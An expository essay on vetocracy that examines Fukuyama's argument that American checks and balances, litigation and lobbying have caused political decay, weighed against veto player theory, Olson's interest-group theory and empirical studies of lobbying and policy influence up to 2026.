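# Vetocracy: whether too many checks on power cause political decay

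## What do veto players, state capacity and political decay mean?

Vetocracy is a system of government in which so many people and bodies can block decisions that the government can no longer act on what majorities want. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama coined the term with the United States in mind. Other writers have since applied it well beyond Congress. Rinehart (2024), in *How the Vetocracy Paralyzes Progress*, blames excessive vetoes for American failures to build homes, nuclear plants, wind projects and railroads.

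Exactly when Fukuyama coined the word is a little uncertain. In a 2016 interview that Rinehart quotes, he said he had coined it in "the book", which Rinehart identifies as *The Origins of Political Order* (2011). Fukuyama might equally have meant the second volume of that work, which appeared in 2014 and deals with decay. Either way, the word was in print by April 2012, when the newspaper columnist Thomas Friedman (2012) reported a conversation with Fukuyama and asked whether America had turned from a democracy into a "vetocracy". Friedman described this as a change from a system that stops anyone from amassing too much power to one in which nobody can gather enough power to make important decisions.

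Fukuyama defined vetocracy in an essay for The American Interest, *The Decay of American Political Institutions* (2013), as the process by which American checks and balances make "collective decision-making based on electoral majorities extremely difficult". He later described it, in *Vetocracy and Climate Adaptation*, as the result of combining a system of many checks with partisan polarization. So having many checks is not enough to make a country a vetocracy. The theory of veto players gives a fairly exact account of what else might be needed for the checks to produce paralysis.

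### Veto players on a line

In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) defines a veto player as any individual or collective actor who must agree before policy can change. He calls those created by the constitution, such as a president or a second chamber, institutional veto players, and those created by party politics, chiefly the parties in a coalition government, partisan veto players. A veto point, by contrast, is a stage in the process at which someone can stop a proposal. One party leader may control several veto points, and a single veto point may give many people a veto, as in the old Polish parliament, where the *liberum veto* let any deputy block all legislation.

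The theory assumes only that each veto player has a favorite policy and prefers whatever lies nearer to it. Suppose the policy is a tax rate, the veto players want rates of 2, 5 and 8, and the present rate, the status quo, is 6. A rise to 7 fails because the players at 2 and 5 would be worse off, and a cut to 5 fails because the player at 8 would be worse off. The same is true of any starting rate from 2 to 8, since the player at 8 would veto any cut and the player at 2 would veto any rise. The three can't agree to change a rate in that range unless they trade this issue against another.

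The veto players can agree on a change when the status quo lies outside the range of their positions. If the status quo is 12, the player at 8 is four points away and will accept anything closer, meaning anything between 4 and 12. The players at 2 and 5 would accept all of that and more. Tsebelis calls the options that every veto player prefers to the status quo the winset of the status quo, and here it runs from 4 to 12.

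| Veto players at | Status quos that nobody can change | What can replace a status quo of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 6 | 4 to 6 | anything between 0 and 12 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 2 to 8 | anything between 4 and 12 |
| 2, 5, 6, 8 | 2 to 8 | anything between 4 and 12 |
| 2, 5, 8, 10 | 2 to 10 | anything between 8 and 12 |
| 2, 10 | 2 to 10 | anything between 8 and 12 |

A fourth player at 6 changes nothing, because anyone at 6 would accept whatever the players at 2 and 8 both accept. A fourth player at 10 widens the blocked range, which now runs from 2 to 10, and halves the room for change when the status quo is at 12. The last row matters most for the argument about vetocracy because it shows that two veto players who stand far apart block more than four who stand closer together, so counting veto players can mislead.

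Real policies have more than one dimension, and the result holds for them in a slightly weaker form. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, considers a legislature that sets a defense budget and a social security budget at once. Each player's acceptable options then form a circle, and the winset is the area where the circles overlap. Adding a player adds a circle, which can shrink the overlap or leave it unchanged but cannot enlarge it. Moving a player farther away along the same line has the same effect. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, calls a player who leaves the overlap unchanged "absorbed", because his position lies within the area that the other players already span.

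A collective veto player such as the House of Representatives, with 435 members, has no single favorite policy because different majorities can form inside it. This lets some small changes pass where three individuals in the same positions would deadlock. Tsebelis uses this to explain why President Clinton's ambitious health care plan failed in the 1990s while smaller health measures later passed.

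In veto player theory, policy will hardly change when there are many veto players whose preferences are far apart. Having few veto players doesn't guarantee change, because a lone ruler who likes the status quo will keep it. The theory also doesn't imply that change is good. Tsebelis declines to take sides, reasoning that people who dislike the status quo will want a system that changes quickly and people who like it will want the opposite. He gives established civil rights as a case where a commitment to leave things alone may be preferable, and the French *ancien régime* as a case for decisiveness. Calling immobility a failure therefore requires a separate argument about what the government ought to be doing.

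### Washington and Westminster

By this method the United States has three veto players in ordinary legislation: the House, the Senate and the president. Britain has one, the party that holds a majority in the House of Commons. Tsebelis leaves out the House of Lords because he counts only institutions with a formal power to block a bill, and the Lords can only delay one before the Commons can overrule them.

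Tsebelis counts veto players in three steps. He starts with the institutions named in the constitution. If a stable majority controls an institution, he replaces it with the parties that make up that majority. He then removes every player that the others absorb. The American count would fall to one, the same as Britain's, if American parties were fully disciplined and one of them held the House, the Senate and the presidency. He keeps it at three because American legislative majorities shift from bill to bill, and he treats the distance between the three as variable over time. In 1993–94, when Democrats controlled all three, their positions were close but not identical.

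In arguments about Congress, divided government means that different parties control the presidency and at least one house of Congress. Polarization means the distance between the parties' positions, together with agreement within each party. By Tsebelis's logic, the effect of polarization should depend on whether government is divided. Under divided government, it drives the veto players apart and shrinks the winset. When one party controls the presidency and both houses, agreement within that party draws the three together and should make change easier. But ending debate in the Senate takes sixty votes, which usually gives the minority party a say as well.

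The count of three also hides a long path. A federal bill normally has to clear these stages:

1. A member introduces the bill, and it goes to a committee.
2. The committee's chair agrees to take it up.
3. The committee votes to send it on.
4. The leaders of the chamber schedule it, and the chamber passes it.
5. The other chamber repeats all of this with its own committees, chairs and leaders, and in the Senate debate must also come to an end.
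6. The two chambers agree on a single text.
7. The president signs it, or two-thirds of both chambers override the president's veto.

If the law costs money, Congress usually has to provide the funds in separate legislation. A British bill also has to pass several veto points, including committees and two chambers, but in normal times one veto player, the government, controls them all. It writes the bill, commands a disciplined majority in the Commons and can outlast the Lords, and the monarch's assent is a formality.

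Budgets show the contrast best. In Britain, as Fukuyama describes it, Treasury civil servants draw up the budget under instructions from the cabinet, and the Commons approves or rejects it in a single vote, usually within a week or two. An American president's budget is only a proposal. Congress works on its own version for months in a series of committees, and the final budget results from countless deals with individual members, whose leaders cannot compel their votes. Fukuyama adds that lobbyists therefore have little reason to approach an ordinary member of a disciplined parliamentary party, but good reason to approach the chair of an important congressional committee, who can rewrite a bill.

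That chair is not a veto player in Tsebelis's sense, because the full House has procedures for taking a bill away from a committee, though it seldom uses them. The chair holds a practical veto, a power to stop things that rests on custom, time or cost rather than on a rule requiring the chair's consent. Lawsuits often work the same way. A court that strikes down a statute exercises a formal power, but a group that sues an agency may get much of what it wants from the delay alone, even if it loses. Fukuyama points out that the losers of a fight in Congress can continue it in the courts while the government is trying to implement the law, as happened with the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law.

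Tsebelis deliberately leaves courts and influential individuals out of his basic count of veto players because some political systems have them and others do not, but Fukuyama's argument depends heavily on them. The result about the line therefore does not automatically apply to vetocracy. It holds for players who can refuse outright, but someone who can only make a decision slower and more expensive may be bought off or waited out. Whether enough such people add up to a real veto has to be judged from the evidence in each case.

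### State capacity

Veto players affect whether a government can make decisions. State capacity is its ability to turn laws and orders into results, such as by collecting taxes, inspecting factories or building infrastructure. The two can vary independently. A parliament with one veto player may pass laws that its officials can't carry out, and a country with a deadlocked legislature may still have an excellent tax office.

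Fukuyama also distinguishes the scope of a state, meaning the range of things it takes on, from its strength, meaning how well it does them. The American state is fairly small by the usual measures, with taxes and public spending below those of most other rich democracies as a share of the economy, but its scope has grown quickly over the past half-century. He cites special education as a case where scope grew and effectiveness did not. Congress mandated services for disabled children in the mid-1970s, and the programs have since grown greatly in size and cost. But the mandate rested on rights, which are hard to weigh against other goods, and Congress left enforcement to courts, which are poorly suited to working within a budget.

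The distinction applies whether one favors big or small government, because people on both sides can object when the state does badly what it has already promised to do. Fukuyama argues that the United States will not get control of the size of its government, including its deficits, until it improves its quality.

The effect of vetoes on state capacity is less settled than the literature on vetocracy tends to suggest. Tsebelis expects both judges and bureaucrats to become more independent where the law is hard to change, since politicians who cannot agree on a new statute cannot easily overrule them. Fukuyama agrees about judges but holds nearly the opposite view of bureaucrats, arguing that court orders and detailed congressional instructions have reduced the autonomy of American agencies. Tsebelis acknowledges that he has less evidence on bureaucrats than on judges, so he and Fukuyama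 disagree on the part of his theory that is less tested. The two views might be reconciled if a divided legislature struggles to rein in an agency through new laws, while existing laws and the courts still limit what the agency can do.

### Decay and decline

The idea of political decay goes back to the Harvard political scientist Samuel Huntington, who introduced it in the journal *World Politics* in 1965 and developed it three years later in a book, *Political Order in Changing Societies*, as EBSCO's *Huntington Examines Processes of Change in Developing Countries* recounts. Huntington separated political development from modernization, whereas many scholars of the time treated it as a part of modernization that would arrive along with cities, schools and newspapers. Modernization brings large numbers of people into politics with new demands. Political development, as he used the term,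 is the growth of organizations and procedures stable enough to handle those demands. When modernization outpaces political development, as he thought it was doing in much of Asia, Africa and Latin America, institutions weaken and the political system decays.

Fukuyama took the term "decay" from Huntington and applied it to the United States. Huntington's decaying states had institutions too new or too weak for the pressure on them, whereas the United States has some of the oldest political institutions in the world. By decay, Fukuyama means that a particular political process, sometimes a single agency, has become dysfunctional because ideas have grown rigid and entrenched groups prevent reform. In both versions, institutions do not fit the society around them.

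Decay in this sense is much narrower than national decline. A country's legislature can fail to pass a budget on time while its economy grows and its universities and army remain strong. Fukuyama says that decay does not put America on a permanent downward course and need not reduce its power relative to other countries, though he thinks decay and decline are related. Figures on economic growth or military strength therefore cannot settle whether American political institutions have decayed, because that requires evidence from the institutions themselves.

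An argument that vetoes cause decay has to show that something changed over time. The House, the Senate and the president have each held a formal veto since 1789, both in periods when Congress passed many major laws and in periods when it did little. The number of formal vetoes therefore cannot by itself explain why American government would work worse now than it did in 1960. Either the veto players' policy preferences have moved further apart or practical vetoes have multiplied, and Fukuyama argues that both have happened.

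## How does Fukuyama argue that checks became a cause of decay?

Fukuyama made his case in the 2013 essay for The American Interest, published a version of it in Foreign Affairs the next year as "America in Decay", and ended his book *Political Order and Political Decay* (2014) with it. The argument has three premises:

1. Courts and Congress have taken over work that administrative agencies do in other rich democracies.
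2. Interest groups can no longer buy politicians outright, but they have found legal ways to influence them.
3. Polarization between two evenly matched parties has turned the old checks and balances into vetoes.

Fukuyama concludes that the United States has become a vetocracy and will struggle to reform itself, because interest groups and others would fight any attempt to remove the current arrangements that benefit them.

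Fukuyama accepts that checks on power are necessary, but argues that the United States limits power too much for the amount of state it has. In a conversation at the Council on Foreign Relations, he explained that the state creates and uses power, that law and democratic accountability limit it, and that a country needs a balance between the state and these limits. He offers no measure of the right balance, so his argument has to rest on showing that particular checks did particular damage.

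### Law first and the state last

Fukuyama traces the imbalance to the order in which American institutions developed. In France, Denmark and Germany, law came first, then a modern state, then democracy. The American colonies inherited English common law, democracy followed independence, and a professional bureaucracy began to form only after the Pendleton Act of 1883, which introduced hiring by merit.

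Whether a country gets a strong civil service before or after mass voting matters because politicians can use government jobs to win votes. According to City Journal's summary of the 2014 book, a strong civil service that existed before mass voting could survive the arrival of democracy. Where voting came first, parties rewarded their supporters with jobs in the Post Office and the customs houses, and reformers later had to end the parties' control of those jobs. For most of the nineteenth century the United States was a "state of courts and parties", a phrase Fukuyama takes from the political scientist Stephen Skowronek. Judges and elected politicians did much of the work that officials did in Europe. Fukuyama thinks this arrangement has returned in the past fifty years.

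The sequence may explain why American agencies have been weaker than Danish ones, but it can't explain decay, because it was the same in 1940 as in 1990. Fukuyama told Bob Bauer (2026), in *Francis Fukuyama Reflects on His Career and the Challenges Facing Liberal Democracy*, that the American state had performed much better between the 1930s and the 1960s, when it built the Hoover Dam and the Tennessee Valley Authority brought electricity to the upper South. Something must then have revived the older way of governing, and Fukuyama points to the laws of the 1960s and 1970s.

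### How courts came to do the work of agencies

Congress passed more than two dozen major civil rights and environmental laws in those years and created agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). It gave the agencies less power to write and enforce rules than their European or Japanese counterparts have, and left much of the monitoring and enforcement to the courts. It also widened standing, the right to bring a suit, to include people only distantly affected by a rule. The legal scholar Robert Kagan calls the result "adversarial legalism". Americans go to court over the kinds of conflict that Swedish or Japanese officials would settle by consulting the parties, and litigation is slow, expensive and hard to predict.

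Fukuyama's main example of how checks became a cause of decay is Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bans job discrimination. He relies on the political scientist Sean Farhang, who argues that Senate Republicans shifted most of its enforcement to private plaintiffs. Private enforcement suits then grew from fewer than 100 a year in the late 1960s to more than 22,000 a year by the late 1990s, and spending on lawyers rose sixfold.

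Title VII took effect only in 1965, so suits under it started from almost nothing. Fukuyama describes the growth as "across the board", but he gives these figures right after discussing job discrimination, and they may cover only that field. They also measure how often people went to court, so they don't show whether an agency with proper powers would have handled the same complaints better.

Fukuyama illustrates the mechanism further with a case from Kagan, the dredging of Oakland Harbor in California. In the 1970s the Port of Oakland planned to deepen its harbor for new, larger container ships. It needed approval from the EPA, the Army Corps of Engineers, two federal agencies that protect fish and wildlife, and the equivalent state agencies. The dredging would bring up toxic material that had to be put somewhere. Opponents challenged one disposal plan after another in court, and each new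 plan added delay and expense. The EPA became defensive and passive in response to the lawsuits. A final plan came only in 1994, at many times the original cost estimate.

A second wildlife agency that wants the same things as the first is "absorbed", in Tsebelis's term, but it can still add delay. If eight offices review a plan in turn and each needs a year, the plan takes eight years even when all of them approve it. More reviews also raise the risk of refusal. If each office has a 90 percent chance of approving and they decide independently, the plan has only a 43 percent chance of passing all eight. Real reviewers read the same reports and tend to agree, so the true odds would be better, but a planner who has to start again after each refusal will still lose years.

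The port of Oakland was delayed, but it did eventually get its plan. Fukuyama doesn't estimate how much harm the earlier plans would have done, so we can't tell how much of the delay was waste. Many of the obstacles were executive agencies. Even if Congress had barred every lawsuit, the port would still have needed permission from those agencies, so the case supports criticism of fragmented government at least as well as it supports criticism of courts.

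### Were the lawsuits a cause or a response?

Much of Fukuyama's own evidence suggests that litigation began as a response to failures elsewhere in government. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People took *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case that ended legal school segregation, to the Supreme Court because segregationists controlled the southern state governments. Progressives distrusted agencies that had run segregated schools or come to serve big business, and conservatives distrusted strong agencies in general. Congress chose a weak enforcement agency and private lawsuits in the same 1964 statute, so neither can be the original cause of the other.

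Litigation could still weaken agencies later, as it seems to have weakened the EPA in Oakland. Fukuyama nearly accepts this order of events when he writes that there may be no alternative to using the courts without a stronger and more unified bureaucracy.

Other writers also date the change to the 1960s and 1970s. Lindsey's *Nick Bagley on why we can't have nice things* discusses a book in which the law professor Nicholas Bagley blames idealistic lawyers and judges of that period for accidentally damaging American government. In *Why America Stopped Building with Marc J. Dunkelman* (2026), Dunkelman, a fellow at Brown University, connects the large number of veto points to institutional failures of the same decades. The date matters for reform because Congress and the courts can change fifty-year-old statutes and doctrines without amending the Constitution, but cannot change the order in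 which law, democracy and the state arose.

Fukuyama contrasts *Brown* with Europe, where justice ministries acting for parliamentary majorities extended rights to minorities, women and gay people. That route requires a willing majority in the legislature. The southern legislatures had none in 1954, and most Black southerners could not vote to change them. Fukuyama doesn't name another way Black southerners could have ended school segregation then.

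His case is stronger for the years after 1964, when Congress had passed a civil rights law and could have given an agency the power to enforce it. Rahman, in *A New Way of Thinking*, attributes the victories of the 1960s to decades of organizing and stresses that new administrative agencies carried out the day-to-day work. So formerly excluded groups may have needed the courts to gain access to the political system, but needed them less for routine enforcement afterward. Relying on an agency would still have required them to trust officials they had good reason to suspect.

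### Interest groups

Fukuyama reports that the number of registered lobbying firms in Washington grew from 175 in 1971 to 2,500 ten years later. In 2009, 13,700 registered lobbyists spent more than $3.5 billion, but that count is of people rather than firms, so it can't be compared with the earlier two. These figures don't settle whether elites have captured the state. The argument about vetoes rests on the ability of organized groups to keep a proposal off the agenda and to persuade Congress to give agencies detailed and conflicting instructions.

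Defenders of interest groups, going back to James Madison, expected many groups to balance each other out. Fukuyama replies with the economist Mancur Olson's point that some interests organize far more easily than others. A few large banks each have a lot to gain from a favorable rule, while millions of customers each lose a little and hardly notice. The groups that reach Congress therefore don't represent the public as a whole. Fukuyama doesn't think separating good civic associations from bad lobbies would solve this. A charity that campaigns against one disease may draw money away from equally deadly ones, and an industry may be right that a regulation is badly designed. This makes reform harder, since any limit on lobbying would also restrict groups with a good case.

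Fukuyama has less evidence that lobbying changes policy. He acknowledges that some political scientists find no measurable effect. He considers this implausible given the money spent, but the spending only proves that clients expect a return. He also argues that lobbyists often work on how agencies apply existing laws, where few people are watching. Their influence there may well be large, but he doesn't measure it. He admits that there may be no direct evidence connecting banks' campaign contributions with particular votes on the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law on financial regulation.

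### Polarization and the budget

Fukuyama's example of polarization is October 2013, when the Tea Party wing of the Republican Party brought about a government shutdown and a crisis over the federal debt limit. By Tsebelis's count, the House was a veto player, but the Tea Party, a minority within one party, was not. The shutdown ended when House leaders allowed a vote on a bill that passed mainly with Democratic support. The faction's veto therefore lasted only while the majority party's leaders held back a bill that most of the House would accept. This fits Fukuyama's claim that polarization makes old checks more obstructive, and it shows that the obstruction depended partly on control of the agenda.

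Fukuyama contrasts Britain's single vote on the budget with Congress's months of bargaining to show the harm that checks do in ordinary years. He describes the president's budget office, which has no formal power over the result, as one more lobbyist for the president's preferences. Congress also authorizes programs in one set of decisions and funds them in another, and nobody plans the resulting budget as a whole.

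The comparison is convincing about speed and coherence. It doesn't show that British budgets are better, because a single vote can pass a bad budget as quickly as a good one.

Financial regulation fits Fukuyama's argument less well. He lists nine federal bodies that share responsibility for it, besides state attorneys general, and says that congressional committees protect their own agencies' territory. He also says that this system was easy to exploit for deregulation in the late 1990s and made it hard to regulate again after the 2008 crisis. If many vetoes preserved the status quo, deregulation should have been difficult too. Fragmentation may have favored deregulation because a bank looking for lighter rules may need only one lenient regulator, whereas effective regulation needs most of them to act together.

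### The loop of distrust

Fukuyama argues that these problems reinforce each other. Americans distrust government, so Congress gives officials detailed rules instead of letting them use their own judgment. The rules make agencies slow and expensive. The public sees poor results and trusts government even less, and Congress responds with more rules. People who expect waste also resist paying taxes, which leaves agencies without the resources to do better.

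Federal purchasing is a simple example. Congress wants agencies to buy cheaply and efficiently, but it also makes them follow the Federal Acquisition Regulations, a set of very detailed procedures that let losing bidders appeal almost endlessly. When purchases go badly, the natural response is to add another procedure.

Poor results plausibly lead to distrust well beyond the United States. Review of Democracy's *Can Democracy Deliver?* (2025) presents an article by Fukuyama, Beatriz Magaloni and Chris Dann, who argue that unmet expectations about infrastructure, security and economic opportunity feed distrust of democratic systems. The role of money is more disputed. In 2013 Fukuyama wrote that resources were not the main source of inefficiency, while the economist Tyler Cowen, in a debate published by The UnPopulist, said that much of state capacity depends on having the money. If Cowen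 is right, simpler procedures would help less than Fukuyama hopes.

The loop explains less well how the decay began. Fukuyama says that distrust has always been part of American politics. Yet he also says that the state performed well from the 1930s to the 1960s, and by the logic of the loop, three decades of good performance should have produced more trust and looser rules. Congress tightened the rules instead. Something outside the loop must have prompted this, and the most likely causes, both of which appear in Fukuyama's own account, are segregation and regulators who served the industries they were supposed to control. The loop better explains why the rules have lasted after many of those abuses ended.

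### Objections from City Journal

The reviewer for City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, took the diagnosis seriously but thought Fukuyama misunderstood agencies, the Constitution and ordinary political disagreement.

Fukuyama wants agencies to have more autonomy, meaning freedom to pursue the long-term public interest without constant instructions from Congress. His model is the early Forest Service under its first chief, Gifford Pinchot. He contrasts it with the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads through a board balanced between the two parties. The reviewer points out that American lawyers have long held nearly the opposite view. They regard bipartisan commissions as the independent agencies, because the president cannot easily control them, and expect an agency with a single head to be more political. The reviewer adds that the Forest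 Service's success may have depended on Pinchot himself, and that a country can't count on finding someone like him to lead every agency.

Fukuyama could answer that an agency needs protection from both Congress and the president, and he has since moved in that direction. In a podcast episode, Persuasion's *The Case Against the Unitary Executive*, he defended legal limits on the president's power to fire officials, arguing that they protect expertise in bodies such as the Federal Reserve. He said that effective government needs a separation of powers within the executive branch as well as between the branches. The Supreme Court nonetheless endorsed a broad presidential power to remove officials in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), with an exception for the Federal Reserve. Goldsmith (2026), in *Caleb Nelson on Slaughter and the “Dictatorial Presidency”*, interviewed a law professor who sees dangers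 in the ruling, especially for the civil service. Fukuyama's later position answers much of the objection. But if a limit on the president can make an agency more competent, then some checks increase state capacity, and the number of checks is a poor guide to how much harm they do.

The reviewer argues that the Founders wanted an energetic government as well as a restrained one, whereas Fukuyama had credited only Alexander Hamilton with an interest in strong government. The reviewer quotes Madison, who in *Federalist* 37 called energy in government essential to security and to the prompt execution of the laws, and also cites George Washington. This corrects Fukuyama's history but does little to weaken his argument, which concerns how the checks work under present-day polarization. Fukuyama has also become more generous to the Founders' design. In *Liberal Democracy Will Revive Because There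 Is No Better Alternative*, Dalmia summarized his view as being that America had succeeded by balancing Jefferson's wish to limit the state with Hamilton's wish to build a strong one, and he agreed that she had put it very well.

The complaint about political disagreement is harder to answer. Fukuyama writes that Congress could have dealt with the banks after 2008 through a short law capping their size or sharply raising their reserve requirements. The reviewer asks how the government would have broken up the banks, since it could have separated their different businesses or split each bank into several smaller ones that still did everything. Capital rules would also have required difficult judgments about the risk of each type of asset. Even a short law can require long regulations. The Volcker Rule, a provision of Dodd-Frank that limits risk-taking by banks, takes up only a few pages of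 the statute, but regulators needed three years and nearly 1,000 pages to put it into practice. If people reasonably disagreed about what to do, Congress's failure to choose Fukuyama's solution doesn't prove political decay.

Fukuyama partly answers this by citing the political scientist Morris Fiorina's finding that most Americans hold moderate views on many issues where activists are far apart. This suggests that on some questions Congress fails to act on what a majority wants. But people who agree on a general position may not support the same bill. Proving a vetocracy would require cases in which a minority stopped a specific measure that a stable majority wanted. The 2013 shutdown comes close to being such a case, but the bank cap does not.

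The reviewer's standard is also too forgiving. The reviewer says that we should judge the Constitution over a reasonable period, and that even the last few decades may be too short. By that standard, a government could fail for a generation and it would still be too early to say it had failed.

### The argument in 2026

Fukuyama's memoir, *In the Realm of the Last Man*, came out in September 2026. He told Bauer that his interest in the state began with the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, where American intervention toppled governments and left no state able to keep order. He said Americans worry so much about government taking away their rights that they are badly prepared to build one. By about 2016 he had come to see the American state as a problem too. He still argues that too much procedure hampers government, and now adds that it drives voters toward populists.

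Fukuyama has become more hopeful about reform. In 2013 he thought both parties were too attached to interest-group money, and Americans too attached to their Constitution, for much to change without a major shock. He now suggests that the years after Trump may bring civil service and permitting reforms that were once out of reach. The Senate was already debating permitting reform in November 2026 (Tucker, 2026, *As the Senate Debates Permitting Reform, Three New Books Point the Way*).

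Fukuyama has also become a defender of checks. According to Hindustan Times' *In the Realm of the Last Man by Francis Fukuyama*, he accuses Trump in the preface to his memoir of bypassing Congress with executive orders and trying to make the country authoritarian. In Noema's *Under Trump, You ‘Petition The King’*, he said the Constitution is all about the separation of powers and "boxing in the executive".

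These views are compatible if one can distinguish checks that stop a president from ruling arbitrarily from procedures that stop agencies from doing what Congress has told them to do. The 2013 premises do not include this distinction, and it is hard to draw in court because opponents of an unlawful executive order and opponents of a dredging plan both ask a judge to block the executive. A rule could limit judges to cases where officials go beyond what the law allows, but opponents of a dredging plan usually claim that officials have done so.

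## How do elites recapture a state, and are checks to blame?

Repatrimonialization is Fukuyama's word for the return of rule through favors, family and friends in a state that used to run on impersonal rules. The sociologist Max Weber called early states "patrimonial" because the ruler treated the state as personal property and staffed it with relatives and friends. A modern state hires by examination, forbids officials to profit from their decisions and treats strangers the same as relatives. In The American Interest, Fukuyama argues that keeping to these rules takes constant effort because people naturally favor their kin and return favors.

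In Francis Fukuyama's account, the merit system took government jobs away from the parties, but the exchange of personal favors then returned in a legal form. American law defines bribery narrowly, as an explicit bargain of a particular favor for a particular payment. A lobbyist who donates and asks for nothing has made no such bargain, but the politician feels obliged and may return the favor months later. Some exchanges involve no money. A member of Congress who attends a conference on derivatives at a fancy resort may hear only the banks' side and come home persuaded.

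Fukuyama concluded in 2013 that the American state was already "thoroughly re-patrimonialized", and compared it with China under the later Han dynasty and France before the Revolution, though he conceded that rules against open nepotism still held. This stretches Weber's term "patrimonial", because a patrimonial ruler owns the government, whereas Fukuyama's lobbyists get favors from a Congress that nobody owns. An independent body with a veto ought to obstruct such a ruler, but a lobbyist may use the same veto to protect a tax break. Checks could therefore prevent capture by a ruler while encouraging capture by outside groups.

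### Olson's theory and its tests

Fukuyama takes his explanation of why favors accumulate from Mancur Olson's *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982). Suppose a tariff earns five firms $100 million and costs 100 million consumers $2 each. The country loses $100 million on balance, but the firms organize and the consumers don't, because each loses so little. Organizing is slow even for the firms, so such groups accumulate over decades of peace, and more of the country's effort goes into dividing wealth instead of creating it. Only a large shock such as war or revolution removes them. Olson used this to explain why Britain grew slowly after 1945 while defeated Germany and Japan grew fast.

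Olson made an exception for "encompassing" organizations, such as a union federation that covers most of a country's workers. An organization that large bears much of the cost of any waste it causes, so it has reason for restraint. The exception makes the theory harder to test, because a simple count of groups mixes harmful ones with harmless ones.

Early tests supported Olson. Kwang Choi (1983), in *A Statistical Test of Olson's Model*, scored industrial countries by how long their interest groups had been building up without a major upheaval, and found slower growth where they had been doing so longer. But countries that had just lost a war were also poor, and could grow fast by rebuilding and copying richer countries. Stephen Knack and Philip Keefer (1997), in *Does Social Capital Have an Economic Payoff?*, measured membership in associations directly across 29 market economies. They did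 not find the damage to growth that Olson predicted, even when they looked separately at unions, parties and professional associations. Jac Heckelman (2007) surveyed the literature in *Explaining the Rain* and judged it supportive on balance, with many mixed results. Olson's mechanism is plausible, but its effect on growth is too uncertain to support much of Fukuyama's argument.

The American lobbying figures don't show steady accumulation either. Fukuyama cites a jump in registered firms that took place between 1971 and 1981. OpenSecrets' *2025 Annual Report* gives lobbying spending of about $3.5 billion in 2009, $3.2 billion in the mid-2010s and a record $5.1 billion in 2025. Consumer prices rose by roughly half between 2009 and 2025, so spending was about the same in both years in real terms. Most of the recent growth came late, with a 14 percent rise in 2025 alone. The number of organizations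 reporting lobbying also rose that year, from 14,061 to 15,768. Olson's theory describes change over decades, so it can't explain a jump in a single year.

### Does money buy policy?

The largest study of lobbying campaigns found that money made little difference to who won. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues picked lobbyists at random from federal disclosure reports and asked each one about their most recent issue. This gave them 98 issues, many of them obscure. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, identified the sides on each issue and followed the outcomes over four years, from the end of the Clinton presidency to the start of George W. Bush's.

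On roughly six issues in ten, policy did not change. The side with more money, staff and campaign contributions won only slightly more often than the poorer side. One reason is that both sides were mixed coalitions, so a rich company might be allied with a small charity against another rich company. Defending the existing policy was a bigger advantage than having more resources.

Fukuyama dismisses such findings as implausible because clients spend so much on lobbying, but Baumgartner and his colleagues offer a better explanation. Wealthy interests had won many of their battles in earlier decades, so existing policy already favored them. A company that won a tax break in 1985 and still pays lobbyists to protect it may be getting excellent value even if they never change any policy. This fits Tsebelis's model well, because a new law needs the agreement of every veto player, so a single refusal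 is enough to keep the old one.

Money may also have more influence on narrow questions than on contested issues, which made up most of those Baumgartner's team found. Brian Richter, Krislert Samphantharak and Jeffrey Timmons (2009), in *Lobbying and Taxes*, found that firms that spent more on lobbying in one year paid lower effective tax rates in the next. That supports Fukuyama's complaint about special exemptions in the tax code, although a firm expecting a tax cut for other reasons might also hire more lobbyists.

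In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined how much middle-income people, affluent people and interest groups each influence US national policy. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed policy changes and checked whether the government adopted each change within four years. For each proposal, they estimated support among people at the middle and the 90th percentile of income, and recorded the positions of major interest groups. Middle-income and affluent people usually agreed, so comparing each group's views with policy separately would have made both look influential. When Gilens and Page put all three measures into one statistical model, the effect of middle-income people's views fell almost to zero, while the effects of affluent people and interest groups remained substantial.

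This evidence fell well short of proving that America was an oligarchy, though newspapers reported it as proof. An income at the 90th percentile was about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, closer to a successful dentist's income than a billionaire's. Omar Bashir (2015) pointed out in *Testing Inferences about American Politics* that the model explained only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien looked only at the 185 proposals on which a majority of middle-income people and a majority of the affluent took opposite sides. The affluent got their way on 53 percent of them.

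Gilens reasonably replies that a group has little power of its own if it gets what it wants only when richer people want it too. A majority count also ignores how strongly each group felt. Still, 53 percent is far from control of the state. The figures also show that affluent people block changes more reliably than they obtain them. A change that only a fifth of them favored had about an 18 percent chance of adoption, and one that four-fifths favored still had only about a 45 percent chance. The evidence on lobbying thus supports the narrower part of Fukuyama's claim, that a system with many vetoes helps organized and well-off people keep what they have.

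### Favors at the White House

In 2025 lobbying shifted toward the president. Bloomberg Government's *Top Lobbying Firms* (2026) puts total lobbying spending at $5.3 billion, slightly above the OpenSecrets figure, and reports that lobbying of the White House and the president's executive office rose by more than 70 percent. Firms close to Trump gained most. Ballard Partners, which once employed his chief of staff, more than quadrupled its revenue to $88 million. Revenue at Checkmate Government Relations, whose managing partner hunts with the president's son, rose from $70,000 to over $22 million.

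The trade figures suggest why. Trump set tariffs by emergency declaration, until the Supreme Court overturned them in February 2026, and he preferred to negotiate case by case. Lobbying of the US Trade Representative's office more than tripled. The Washington Examiner's *The New Golden Age of lobbying* likewise attributes the boom to arbitrary federal policy, which gives every company a reason to seek an exemption. To get relief from a president's tariff, an importer has to persuade only the president, instead of the two chambers of Congress that would have to change a tariff written into law.

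These figures leave out advisers who avoid registering as lobbyists, and they show what clients paid for access but not whether they got anything for it. Both chambers of Congress also remained the most lobbied bodies in the federal government. Still, the figures fit Weber's idea of patrimonial rule better than anything in the 2013 essay does, because the clients were paying for closeness to a ruler.

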